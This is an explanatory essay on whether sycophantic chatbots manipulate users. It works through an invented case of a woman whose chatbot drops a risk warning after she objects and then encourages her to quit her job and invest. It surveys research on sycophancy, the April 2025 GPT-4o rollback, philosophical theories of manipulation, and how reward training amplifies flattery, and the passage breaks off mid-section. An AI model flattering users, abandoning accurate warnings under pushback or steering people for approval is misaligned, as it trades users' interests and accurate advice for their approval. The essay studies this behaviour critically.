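# Tailoring or Manipulation? Intention, Evidence and Responsibility When AI Systems Harm Their Users

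## What does it mean to ask whether an AI system tailored its replies or manipulated someone?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a large language model, a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to produce more text. Chatbots adapt to the people who write to them, and can answer the same question bluntly for one person and gently for another, depending on what each has written before. This is usually useful, but sometimes it leaves the person worse off, and a dispute follows about whether the system manipulated them or only responded to what they wrote. The dispute involves the philosophy of manipulation, experiments with language models, and the law of intention and fault.

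The following case is invented. Mara has a salaried job, some savings and a friend who is starting a business. Over two weeks she asks a chatbot whether to leave the job and put the savings into the business. The chatbot belongs to a small company and runs on a larger firm's model. On the first day the reply lists risks, including that she and her friend have no written agreement. Mara objects that she has heard enough of this from her family, and the next reply leaves that risk out. As her messages become longer and more excited, the replies become warmer and more encouraging. At the end of the second week she resigns and invests. The business fails within a year and she loses the money.

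Conversations like Mara's are common. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, sorted about 639,000 conversations by machine. About 6% sought personal guidance, and of those, 26% concerned careers and 11% personal finance. An automated grader found excessive agreement or praise in 9% of the guidance conversations, and in 18% of those where the user pushed back. One of the paper's examples of a bad reply is agreeing that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". Real cases can also be stranger than that of Mara, who only wanted advice. The Standard's *I applied to be pope* describes an Amsterdam IT worker who came to regard ChatGPT as something like "a digital girlfriend". He talked to it for up to five hours a night, gave up his freelance work and hired two developers to build an app around its persona.

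### Three histories behind one transcript

Mara's transcript fits at least three accounts of how it came about.

The excitement in the replies could be a reflection of Mara's own. A language model continues the text it is given, and by the second week that text consists largely of Mara's excitement and earlier replies that shared it, so another excited reply is the most likely continuation. Anthropic uses this effect when it tests new models. It gives a model the opening of a real conversation in which an older version flattered the user, and the model treats the flattery as its own, which makes it harder to change direction.

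The warmth could also be a habit. If users gave encouraging replies higher ratings during training, then training would have made the system more encouraging in general, before Mara sent her first message.

Alternatively, the encouragement may be a means to an end. On this account, the model produces warm replies because they keep Mara writing or bring her closer to investing. If gloomy replies had held her attention longer, the model would have produced those instead.

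### How developers train a language model

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the network processes a vast body of text and at each point predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make that token slightly more probable. The result is a base model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that a base model completes text rather than following instructions, and that it reproduces the patterns in its training data indiscriminately.

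Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning on example requests paired with good answers. InstructGPT, an early assistant model, trained on about 13,000 examples written by people. Modern systems often use millions, many of them machine-written. Reinforcement learning often follows. The model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come from a reward model, a second network trained on people's comparisons between answers. Some developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

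AI models can also act as raters. To reduce flattery in relationship advice, Anthropic had Claude write two replies to each invented scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. Developers can also reward answers in mathematics and code for being verifiably correct, a method that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists alongside human feedback.

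A released model's weights normally stay fixed during a conversation. Between Mara's first day and her fourteenth, only the input changes, as the conversation gets longer and any memory feature adds notes from earlier chats. Whichever history is true, then, the drift towards encouragement came from fixed weights and changing input.

### Sycophancy and where it comes from

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. User ratings can contribute to it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT led to replies that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes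 together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update on the basis of those users' reaction and began to withdraw it within days.

Approval is a poor guide to good advice partly because it comes early. Mara would have clicked thumbs-up in the second week, months before the business failed. Anthropic found a similar pattern in a separate study of user-rated conversations. Conversations with a marked potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions got more thumbs-up than average. Approval fell below average where users appeared to have acted on distorted values or on a course of action the chatbot had laid out, but users who appeared to have acted on false beliefs still rated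 their conversations favourably. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants said they trusted a sycophantic model more than a non-sycophantic one, judged its responses to be better and thought they were more likely to use it again. A company that trains on ratings or return visits therefore creates an incentive for flattery, meaning that flattery raises the reward in training, whether or not the model learns to flatter.

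Ratings may still explain less sycophancy than many researchers have assumed. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) examined three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. They measured how often each copy abandoned a correct answer when challenged, echoed the user's stated opinions, and validated or indulged users who described personal dilemmas. On the last measure, which is the closest to Mara's situation, the base models scored between 41% and 53%, and the same models scored between 74% and 84% after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then moved those scores by at most four points. It raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and measure, by 4.2 points on average.

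Raters' taste may still contribute to sycophancy, however. In all three model families, the preferred answers were more sycophantic than the rejected ones on a measure the researchers took from the models' internals. Much of the fine-tuning data also came from larger commercial models that had themselves gone through preference training, so a liking for flattery could have entered that way. Results from three small models also do not establish what happens in the large ones that most people use.

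*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins. The study put multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants. In one condition, a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question. Every base model already shifted towards the suggested answer, and shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than from a stranger with a record of being wrong. In another condition, the user objected after the model had answered, without giving a reason or naming an alternative. The three base models on which this test worked mostly kept their correct answers. Most of the finished assistants gave up more than half of the correct answers they were least confident in, and this behaviour was already present after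 supervised fine-tuning.

Both behaviours could have occurred in Mara's two weeks of career advice. Her evident wish to leave her job is a claim in the prompt, and a pull towards it would originate in pre-training, as the reflection history supposes. The system dropped its warning about the written agreement after she objected, which looks more like a habit from post-training. But Yao and colleagues measured only single-letter answers in exchanges of at most two turns, so their findings may not carry over to conversations like Mara's.

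### Tailoring, matching and steering

Tailoring here means any change in a system's output that depends on who the user is or what the user has said. The term applies whatever causes the change and whether the change is good or bad. Replying in Portuguese to a message in Portuguese is tailoring, and so is giving a child a simpler explanation.

Matching is tailoring that follows the user's stated or inferred state, whatever that state is. If Mara had been leaning towards keeping her job, a matching system would have supported that plan instead. Steering is tailoring selected because it moves the user towards some outcome, and it would change if it stopped doing so. The distinction depends on what would have happened in other circumstances, so a single transcript cannot show which one occurred. Neither term implies that the tailoring was good or bad for the user. Matching may have cost Mara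 her savings, while a tutoring program that chooses each exercise for its effect on what the pupil learns is steering to the pupil's benefit.

The reflection history is a case of matching, and the means history is a case of steering. Habit is harder to classify. A habit of praising whatever the user favours is matching, while a habit of praising everybody's plans is hardly tailoring. Either habit would persist in the released model after it had stopped earning good ratings, so neither is steering by that model. The answer may change if "the system" includes the company's routine of collecting ratings and retraining. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) raises this possibility for recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media. It suggests that repeated retraining on short-term measures might push such a system towards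 long-term strategies that manipulate users and raise profits, even if no single version plans ahead.

The difference matters when interpreting real conversations. Anthropic analysed about 1.5 million of them from one week in December 2025 and concluded that the potential for harm came from users handing over their judgement and "Claude obliging rather than redirecting". This describes matching, and it may well be correct. The evidence is that users asked for the outputs and accepted them with little resistance, but the conversations would look much the same if the system had learned to hold people's attention by agreeing with them.

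Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, use "steering" for something else. They change a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, and observe how the output changes. For example, Yang and colleagues computed the average difference between a model's activations on answers that agreed with the user and on answers that did not. When they added a multiple of that difference to the activations as the model ran, an automated judge's average sycophancy score for one model rose from 23 to 49.5 out of 100. In such experiments, researchers change the model's behavior. This technique is called activation intervention here.

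### Four questions that people run together

Someone who asks whether the chatbot manipulated Mara may be asking whether the influence was manipulative, whether the system had an aim, whether the influence caused her loss, or who should be held responsible for it. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

Whether the influence was manipulative depends on what manipulation is. Writers usually distinguish it from both rational persuasion and coercion, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains that they disagree about what defines it, whether it is always wrong, and in particular whether it must be hidden. The entry's examples of tactics that people ordinarily call manipulative include exaggerating the advantages of one option and understating those of another, and Mara's later replies may have done both.

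An aim is a property of the system itself, and an incentive in training does not prove that the system has one. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system may fail to act on an incentive because it had too little data, training or capacity. They reserve "intent" for behaviour that an observer can understand as part of a reasoning or planning process directed at some objective. Having an aim does not make a system's influence manipulative, since the tutoring program also has an aim.

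It is unclear whether the chatbot caused Mara to resign. She might have done so anyway, and her friend was presumably encouraging her too. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from its transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. Under one definition of harm that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. Applying this definition to Mara requires deciding what "without it" means, since she might have acted differently with no chatbot than with one that kept repeating its first-day warnings. Experiments can compare groups of users, and participants who had dealt with a sycophantic model did become less willing to repair a personal conflict, but a difference between groups does not show what influenced a particular person.

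Four parties' intentions may matter in deciding who is responsible for the loss: the model's, if it can have any, and those of the developer that trained it, the deployer that built a product on it, and the user. Developer and deployer are often different companies, as in Mara's case, and a deployer can add instructions that the developer never sees. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that a system can have an intention to manipulate by virtue of its designer's intention, although this becomes more complicated once the system acts autonomously. A developer may also have foreseen a harm without wanting it, or failed to foresee one that it should have. Some legal rules don't require intention. Market manipulation, for example, must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

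How much responsibility a developer bears for sycophancy depends partly on its origin. Yang and colleagues observe that explanations based on ratings tend to attribute the fault to users' preferences, while their own results point to developers' choices of training data. But training on ratings is also a developer's choice, so the contrast is not sharp. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that interpreting user feedback correctly was ultimately its own responsibility.

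Mara's intentions count as well. People can ask a system to influence them, for example to help them study more, and it is hard to call the result manipulation if they understood what they were asking for. Mara asked the chatbot whether she should resign. If she had told it on the first day to talk her into resigning, her complaint would be much weaker.

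## Does manipulation require an intention to manipulate?

People who manipulate others usually want something from them. A manager who flatters an employee into taking an extra shift wants the shift covered, and uses flattery because it works. A chatbot may not want anything. If manipulation requires an intention, then a chatbot without intentions cannot have manipulated Mara, whatever it wrote to her. Philosophers disagree about whether it does, with views ranging from requiring a deliberate plan to requiring no intention at all, but they have mostly used examples about relatives, politicians and salespeople.

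An intention to manipulate is different from an intention to harm. In *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, Kate Manne discusses the heroine of the film *Amélie*, who secretly arranges other people's happiness. Amélie convinces a widow that the husband who abandoned her had wanted to reconcile before he died. Manne calls this manipulative, although Amélie means well and most of the results are pleasant. By the same reasoning, a developer's wish to make users feel better would not be enough to defend a flattering chatbot.

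### Intention in the main theories

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups most theories of manipulation into three families. The first treats manipulation as influence that bypasses or damages the target's reasoning. The second treats it as trickery, which leads the target into a false belief, an unfitting emotion or some other fault, and the third as pressure that falls short of coercion. All three describe what happens to the target, so any of them could in principle cover a chatbot that has no mind.

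Most philosophers have nevertheless defined manipulation partly by the influencer's state of mind. Jason Hanna, who thinks that manipulation makes deliberation worse, specifies that the manipulator uses non-rational means intentionally. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver describe someone who applies pressure in "a deliberate and calculated way". Philosophers who see manipulation as trickery disagree about whether the manipulator's state of mind matters. For Claudia Mills, a manipulator knowingly presents bad reasons as good ones. Anne Barnhill's definition requires only that the influence makes someone fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion, typically against that person's own interests. Mara was therefore manipulated under Mills's definition only if somebody knew that the encouragement she received was unjustified, whereas under Barnhill's it could be enough that the encouragement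 was unjustified.

### Deliberate manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. People normally target and exploit on purpose, and two other definitions mention intention explicitly. Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. For Massimo Renzo, the manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, in order to make those efforts fail. The person may then do something she has no good reason to do, or do the right thing for the wrong reason.

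Renzo's definition is demanding because the manipulator has to aim at the failure of reasoning and not only at the result. A salesman may want his commission and not care whether the customer reasons well. Renzo could answer that the salesman exaggerates on purpose and so intends the bad reasoning as a means, but this is less plausible when the salesman has just learned which phrases sell.

Mara's case raises a similar problem. If the chatbot's replies reflected her own excitement, or came from a general habit of encouragement, the model had no intention to manipulate her and did not do so. If it encouraged her as a means to an end, whether it manipulated her depends on how the encouragement worked. The chatbot would fit Renzo's definition if it didn't mention the lack of a written agreement because the warning might have stopped her from investing, but it might not if it wrote warmly because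 warmth kept her typing and it registered nothing about her reasons.

Susser and colleagues also require that the influence be hidden. Mara could see that the replies were encouraging, but not why a warning had disappeared from them. The philosopher Michael Klenk argues against this requirement in *(Online) Manipulation*. In one of his cases, taken from Gorin, a man is competing for a promotion with a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness until she relapses. He manipulates her, though he makes no secret of what he is doing. Klenk adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, whether a car salesman's ploy was manipulation would depend on whether the buyer saw through it. For the same reason, a notice telling users that a chatbot may flatter them would not settle whether the chatbot manipulates them.

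The case for requiring intention is stronger than the case for requiring secrecy. In *Manipulative Actions*, Robert Noggle retells a story about B. F. Skinner, the psychologist known for his work on conditioning. Skinner's students supposedly agreed to pay attention only when he stepped towards the door, and before long he was lecturing from the hallway. If the students had made no agreement and had looked up because they could hear him better near the door, the same conditioning would have led him into the hallway, but few people would say that the students had manipulated him. Intention theorists would predict this difference in judgment, because the two versions differ in what the students were trying to do.

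### Recklessness and unconscious motives

Marcia Baron argues for a weaker requirement in *The Mens Rea and Moral Status of Manipulation* (2014). Mens rea is the legal term for the mental element of an offence, though Baron's subject is ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her view that manipulation can consist of "a combination of intent and recklessness". The manipulator aims to get someone to do what he wants and is reckless about how he does it. He need not intend to mislead anyone, and he need not be aware of his own intention. On this account, the salesman who has learned which phrases sell is a manipulator.

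The means history supplies the aim that Baron requires, but it is harder to say whether the chatbot was reckless. In law, recklessness usually involves awareness of a risk. If a human adviser had warned Mara about the missing written agreement and then dropped the warning, this would be good evidence of recklessness, because the warning would show that he knew about the risk. A chatbot's earlier warning shows that the system could produce it, which is weaker evidence of awareness.

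Baron's account also requires us to say what the chatbot manipulated Mara into doing. If its warmth served to keep her writing, it would have manipulated her into continuing to chat, while her resignation and investment would be consequences of its recklessness. The difference may not matter to someone who has lost her savings, but it affects what an investigator has to look for, since a system can seek longer conversations without representing anything about money.

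In the other two histories, the model has no aim for Mara, so on Baron's account it does not manipulate her, even if it is reckless. But a company that wants users to return, and does not check how its training brings them back, fits Baron's description fairly well. The Stanford entry mentions a similar option, on which an algorithm is manipulative because its designer took too little care to prevent it from influencing users in manipulative ways.

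Manne loosens the requirement further by allowing unconscious motives. In her example, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her less attention than she thinks they should. The presents make the relatives feel guilty. Joan does not consciously intend this, yet her behaviour looks like a manipulative attempt to produce guilt. Manne also suggests that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to.

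A footnote in *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* states that manipulative behaviour has to be intentional, but that intentional behaviour need not be entirely deliberate or transparent to the person. On this view, Joan's case is not one of manipulation without intention, so it is not a precedent for unintentional manipulation by machines. Joan has a motive that she does not recognise, which explains why she gives such large presents and why they go to the neglectful relatives. If a chatbot had a comparable internal state, the absence of any stated aim in its replies would be weak evidence against an intention to manipulate, just as Joan's sincere denials would be. But a habit of encouragement is not an unconscious motive if no such state produces it. It is also unclear whether "unconscious" means the same thing for a system that may have no conscious motives.

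### Children and people who manipulate by habit

Some theories require complicated intentions for manipulation, which makes young children a difficult case, because they sometimes behave in ways that adults call manipulative but are unlikely to have such intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty about people for whom manipulation has become a habit or part of their personality. It quotes Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, who describes manipulation by some patients with personality disorders as consistent, frequent and integral to how they deal with others. Such a patient may make a nurse feel guilty without planning to. It would be odd for a theory to imply that these patients and young children cannot manipulate anyone, even if their condition or age makes them less blameworthy.

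These cases are a problem for Renzo's view, but much less of one for Baron's. A four-year-old who cries until her father buys sweets probably has no thought of making him reason badly, but she does want the sweets. Defenders of the demanding views could say that she is only nagging, or that she is still learning to manipulate. That seems strained, and it is simpler to accept that a manipulator needs only a simple aim. The examples do not show that something with no aims at all can manipulate.

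Habitual manipulators look closer to the habit history, but a person's habit of causing guilt serves needs she still has, and it might weaken if people stopped giving in to it. A released model would keep praising users however badly they responded, so the comparison fits the developer's cycle of rating and retraining better than it fits the model Mara used.

### Indifference and the function of a reply

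Klenk's original account of manipulation, in *(Online) Manipulation*, has two conditions. The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something through a certain method, and he disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing so. He would have used the same method even if it had revealed none. Klenk first called such influence "careless" and later "indifferent", because manipulators often plan with great care.

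This view has surprising implications. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Klenk discusses Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because she expects sound arguments to win. Klenk thinks she is manipulating them, since she would switch to something else if it worked better. So a chatbot could manipulate Mara with entirely accurate replies. Parents who distract a small child instead of explaining also count as manipulators on this view, but Klenk thinks manipulation is often permissible and does not define it as wrong.

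Klenk's notion of indifference is fairly close to that of steering, which is influence that would change if it stopped working. Klenk also asks whether the influence would change if it stopped showing the user her reasons. A tutoring program steers its pupils, but it is not indifferent in Klenk's sense if its designers have made it choose exercises that help pupils see why an answer is right. A program that switched to flattery whenever flattery raised the pupils' scores would be indifferent.

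The original definition refers to what the manipulator aims at and disregards, which again seems to require a mind. Klenk therefore offers a functional version in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024). To count as manipulation, an influence must have the function of affecting the target, and the chosen means must not have the function of revealing reasons. One of his examples is automated A/B testing, in which software shows different page designs to different visitors and adopts whichever sells most. The winning design may make it exhausting to cancel a subscription, although the site's owner never meant to trick anybody. In *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (Cardiff University, 2024), Klenk explains that saying YouTube's recommender "wants" people to stay on the site is a metaphor, but one based on a fact about what the system optimises.

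For a trained language model, "function" could mean one of several things, including the purpose for which the company offers the chatbot. If the company offers it as a source of career advice, the function of its replies is to give people reasons, and flattery is a malfunction. This reading is too lenient, because companies could clear their products of manipulation by describing them well.

Function could also depend on selection, as it often does in biology. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps to explain why animals have hearts, so pumping is their function. Similarly, the function of a kind of reply would be the effect that led the training algorithm to make such replies more probable. If Mara's chatbot learned to encourage users because earlier users clicked thumbs-up, the function of its encouragement is to win approval. Winning approval is an effect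 on people, and a different one from showing them reasons, so habitual encouragement could be manipulative on Klenk's account. It could be manipulative even though the released model is not steering, because a function acquired in training does not depend on what the model would do now.

The verdict then depends on where the habit came from. If the model picked it up in supervised fine-tuning, as the results of Yang and colleagues suggest, it learned to praise people from examples that contained praise, not from the effect of praise on anyone. Approval would then explain the habit at most indirectly. Two chatbots could therefore have the same disposition and write Mara identical replies, yet only one would be manipulative. Some readers will take this as an objection to the selection reading, but people accept something similar about Skinner's students, whose behaviour was the same in both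 versions of the story.

Users tend to give high ratings to both clear, accurate answers and flattering ones, so the informative part of a reply may have the function of revealing reasons while the praise around it does not. On the selection reading, the encouragement has no function of affecting Mara under the reflection history, because pre-training rewards accurate prediction of text regardless of the text's effect on a reader.

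In 2024 Klenk treated chatbots tuned for their effect on users as a possible future development. The reward for thumbs-up clicks in OpenAI's April 2025 update came close to that. To detect indifference, Klenk suggests comparing the actual reply with the one a system aiming to reveal reasons would have given. In Mara's case, that reply would presumably have kept the warning about the written agreement, perhaps in gentler words. The difference between the two replies is evidence that something went wrong, but an incompetent adviser who forgot the warning would produce the same difference, and so would a model that was only continuing Mara's excitement. The comparison therefore cannot identify manipulation without separate evidence of the reply's purpose.

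### Manipulation by algorithms

Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson reach a similar position by a different argument in their chapter "Manipulative Machines" (2022), which they summarise in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024). They imagine an Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to show people videos and advertisements that interest them, measuring interest by viewing time and clicks. The algorithm learns to show American users of all kinds extremist videos urging insurrection, along with gun advertisements. Some users sympathise, while others are repelled but cannot stop watching. The engineer did not foresee this.

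The engineer was not trying to manipulate users, but Pepp and colleagues find it tempting to say that someone or something manipulated at least the repelled ones. They propose that a feature or behaviour manipulates people if it tends to influence them in ways that bypass rational decision-making and this tendency partly explains why it is there. The algorithm shows the videos partly because they hold people's attention for longer than people would rationally have chosen. The algorithm is therefore the manipulator, and the company is responsible for taking precautions before releasing it.

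Mara's chatbot fits this less neatly than the Instagram algorithm does. The algorithm learned from viewing time, and it caused more viewing. A chatbot trained on approval learned from clicks, but Mara's complaint is about her job and her savings. If the model learned to encourage people because encouragement pleases them without engaging their judgement, then it manipulated Mara into feeling pleased. Connecting this to the investment requires a further argument, for example that people take larger risks when they feel confident and approved of.

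According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pepp and colleagues hold that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, and that manipulation proper requires intent. Their own summary makes the bolder claim that calling algorithms manipulative is neither metaphorical nor imprecise. Sven Nyholm more cautiously speaks of "manipulation-like" influences. This term avoids attributing a mind to software, but it leaves open which influences are sufficiently like manipulation and whether they deserve the same response.

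We can also take Mara's complaint seriously without finding a manipulator. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk separates acting manipulatively from being manipulated. He proposes that manipulated behaviour is behaviour that an injustice explains, in the relevant sense, so technology can leave people manipulated by enabling injustice. On this view, the model's state of mind is irrelevant. The dispute would be about whether Mara suffered an injustice, perhaps because a company sold her flattery as advice, and that may be no easier to decide.

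### Do honest mistakes, buildings and the weather manipulate people?

Philosophers have often kept intention in the definition because, without it, the definition seems to count too many kinds of influence as manipulation. Pepp and colleagues give the example of Daniel, who has been sober for three months after leaving a partner with whom he drank heavily. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like that partner and suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger's appearance has influenced Daniel without engaging his reason, but the stranger has not manipulated him.

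Their condition about explanation rules out this case as manipulation, because the stranger does not look that way because of any effect on Daniel. It also rules out the weather. A week of rain may push an unhappy employee into resigning, but rain does not fall because of its effect on employees. The students who looked up because they could hear Skinner better did not manipulate him either, since the effect on Skinner does not explain why they looked up.

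A pillar that happens to send shoppers past the chocolate influences them by accident, as rain does. A supermarket that puts chocolate by the till because people buy it on impulse is influencing them on purpose. A shop layout that spread because shops with it sold more, although no manager understood why, falls between these cases. On the accounts of Klenk and of Pepp and colleagues, this layout could be manipulative. That conclusion seems acceptable, and the layout is a good model for what training does to a chatbot.

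Some accounts of manipulation exclude honest mistakes more easily than others. Suppose Mara's friend sincerely gave her a sales forecast that contained an arithmetic error. He offered the forecast because he believed it was a reason to invest, so he was not indifferent in Klenk's sense, and the error was not there because of its effect on her. But he would count as a manipulator under any definition based only on whether Mara ended up with a false belief.

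The conditions that Pepp and colleagues set are still somewhat too broad. A newborn's cry appears to meet them, since it exists partly because it moves adults to act before they have thought about it, but few people would say that newborns manipulate their parents. Klenk could answer that the cry also has the function of revealing a reason, which is that the baby needs something. The example suggests that an account that doesn't require intention needs a condition about reasons as well as one about selection.

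Klenk acknowledges a more general version of the problem in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*. If language models are indifferent to truth, as he is inclined to think, they may all be manipulative all the time, and the word would no longer separate legitimate from illegitimate uses. Requiring that the influence have a purpose helps answer this objection, because a model that merely continues a text is not trying to affect anyone, and its output need not have that function. Developers who reward accurate, well-supported answers may also give those answers the function of revealing reasons. These points weaken the objection, but answering it takes detailed knowledge of how a particular model was trained, which outsiders often lack.

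A definition of manipulation can still be too broad even if it requires intention. People dress up for job interviews intending to make an impression by non-rational means, but this is not usually considered manipulation.

### Judging by the effect on the user

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes a standard that requires neither an intention nor a function. A statement by an AI system is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and deceptive if it leads them away from the beliefs they would endorse under those conditions. Roughly, these are conditions in which people can judge better than they can now, though not perfectly. For Mara, they might include having the warning about the written agreement in front of her and enough time to think about it.

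The verdict under this standard is the same for all three histories, because it depends on the statement's effect and not its source. This helps someone who has a transcript but no access to the model. The verdict is still hard to reach, since nobody knows what a better-placed Mara would have chosen. She might have read every warning and invested anyway, in which case the replies did not manipulate her, even if the system was pursuing her investment and would have used any method that worked. The failure of the business does not show that she was manipulated, because people can endorse a risk under good conditions and still lose.

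An honest error in a chatbot's reply can count as deceptive by this standard. That would be a serious fault in an account of what people ordinarily mean by deception, but Tarsney can accept it because he argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people usually apply to one another. He suggests far-reaching transparency requirements and defensive systems that add context to AI-generated statements, and these remedies also work without evidence about intention. A defensive system could have restored the missing warning alongside the chatbot's reply.

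Noggle's own theory, the mistake account (2025), lies between the standards based on effects and those based on intention. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or attention to the wrong things, while pressure induces akrasia, which is acting against one's better judgement. The summary does not mention intention, but Klenk describes a 2020 version of the account as focusing on the intention to induce a mistake.

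Whether a system without intentions can manipulate depends on which of these versions we adopt. If manipulation only requires influence that works through a mistake, Mara's chatbot may have manipulated her under any of the three histories, by leading her to pay too little attention to the missing agreement. But her friend with the faulty forecast would have manipulated her too. If manipulation also requires an intention, the friend did not manipulate her, and neither did the chatbot if it had no such intention.

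Shlomo Cohen rejects the search for a strict definition of manipulation. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) says that philosophy lacks a broad theory of the subject. Cohen's own proposal, which the Stanford entry summarises, is that manipulation is a cluster concept. No set of features is both necessary and sufficient, and cases resemble clear examples to varying degrees. The metaphor of operating a person like a machine connects them. The relevant features include an intention to influence someone in this way, getting into the person's head, exploiting psychological weaknesses, a lack of transparency, unwanted effects, and behaviour that is unexpected in the situation.

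A chatbot that lacks an intention to manipulate is therefore a less typical manipulator, but it may still be one. Several of the other features may be present in Mara's case whichever history is true. She lost her savings, she could not see why the warning had gone, and she had expected advice. It is less certain that the replies exploited a weakness, since they followed an enthusiasm she had expressed openly. The means history most resembles the clear examples, and the reflection history least.

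Cohen's view probably describes how people use the word better than the strict definitions do, but it is less useful to anyone who needs a yes or a no, such as a regulator deciding whether a product breaks a rule against manipulation. Cohen also denies that manipulation is typically bad, so on this view a company could admit that its chatbot was somewhat manipulative without admitting any wrong. Barnhill has suggested that, for many practical purposes, identifying the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint matters more than agreeing on a definition. In Mara's case, that feature is that the warning disappeared after she objected to it.

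### Verdicts on Mara's three histories

The verdicts below concern the chatbot alone. The companies behind it might satisfy an account that the model does not.

| Account | Reflection of Mara's excitement | Habit from training | Means to an end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues | No | No | Yes, if it covertly targeted her weaknesses |
| Gorin, Renzo | No | No | Yes, if it deliberately disregarded her reasons (Gorin) or worked against them (Renzo) |
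| Baron | No | No | Yes, if a model can be reckless |
| Manne | No | No, unless a motive lay behind the habit | Yes, if the aim counts as a motive |
| Klenk | No | Yes, if training favoured encouragement for its effect on people | Yes, unless showing her reasons explained the replies |
| Pepp and colleagues | No | Yes, if encouragement persisted because it bypassed people's judgement | Yes, if the replies bypassed her judgement |
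| Tarsney | Yes, if a better-placed Mara would have chosen otherwise | Same | Same |
| Noggle, without intention | Yes, if the replies worked through a mistake | Same | Same |
| Noggle, with intention | No | No | Yes, if it intended the mistake |
| Cohen | Weak resemblance | Somewhat stronger resemblance | Strongest resemblance |

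## How can training produce manipulative behaviour that nobody intended?

For Klenk and for Pepp and colleagues, whether Mara's chatbot manipulated her out of habit depends on where the habit came from. Carroll and colleagues describe two ways a system can learn manipulation its designers didn't intend. It can imitate manipulative text or learn whatever behaviour is rewarded, which sometimes includes manipulation.

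### Imitation and reward

Many novels depict manipulation, and a base model that predicts such text well can also write it when a prompt calls for it. Developers cannot easily filter this material out because manipulation is often subtle.

In reward-based training, unlike in pre-training, a system's score depends on how people respond, so its effect on them matters. A recommender rewarded for viewing time might lead people into long video series, since viewers who have watched six episodes are reluctant to stop. Carroll and colleagues also mention that language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, possibly because a confident tone wins over the people who rate the answers.

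Reward can also amplify behaviour that a model first learned by imitation. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) model this mathematically in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, using a standard idealisation of reinforcement learning from human feedback in which training maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The optimal trained model multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation, and rescales the results to add up to one.

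Suppose that a starting model agrees with a user's false belief in 1% of its replies, and that agreement earns a reward of 1 while correction earns 0. Agreement rises to 2.7% when β, the strength of optimisation, is 1, and to 99.6% when β is 10. A model that never agreed at the start would stay at zero however strong the optimisation, because this kind of reward can only amplify existing behaviour. The model can acquire that behaviour through imitation.

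Under weak optimisation, sycophancy increases if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high scores can increase sycophancy even if agreeing replies score lower on average, so a developer who checks only the averages may miss the risk. Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps favouring agreement were common in their experiments. They propose a penalty on agreement just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above the starting model's level. This would leave in place the starting model's existing sycophancy, which may be substantial, since Yang and colleagues found that most of the increase came before preference training.

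### Incentives and causal influence diagrams

Carroll and colleagues explain how to use a causal influence diagram to look for incentives. Arrows in the diagram connect a system's decisions, the features of the world they affect, and the reward. Their example is a content recommender.

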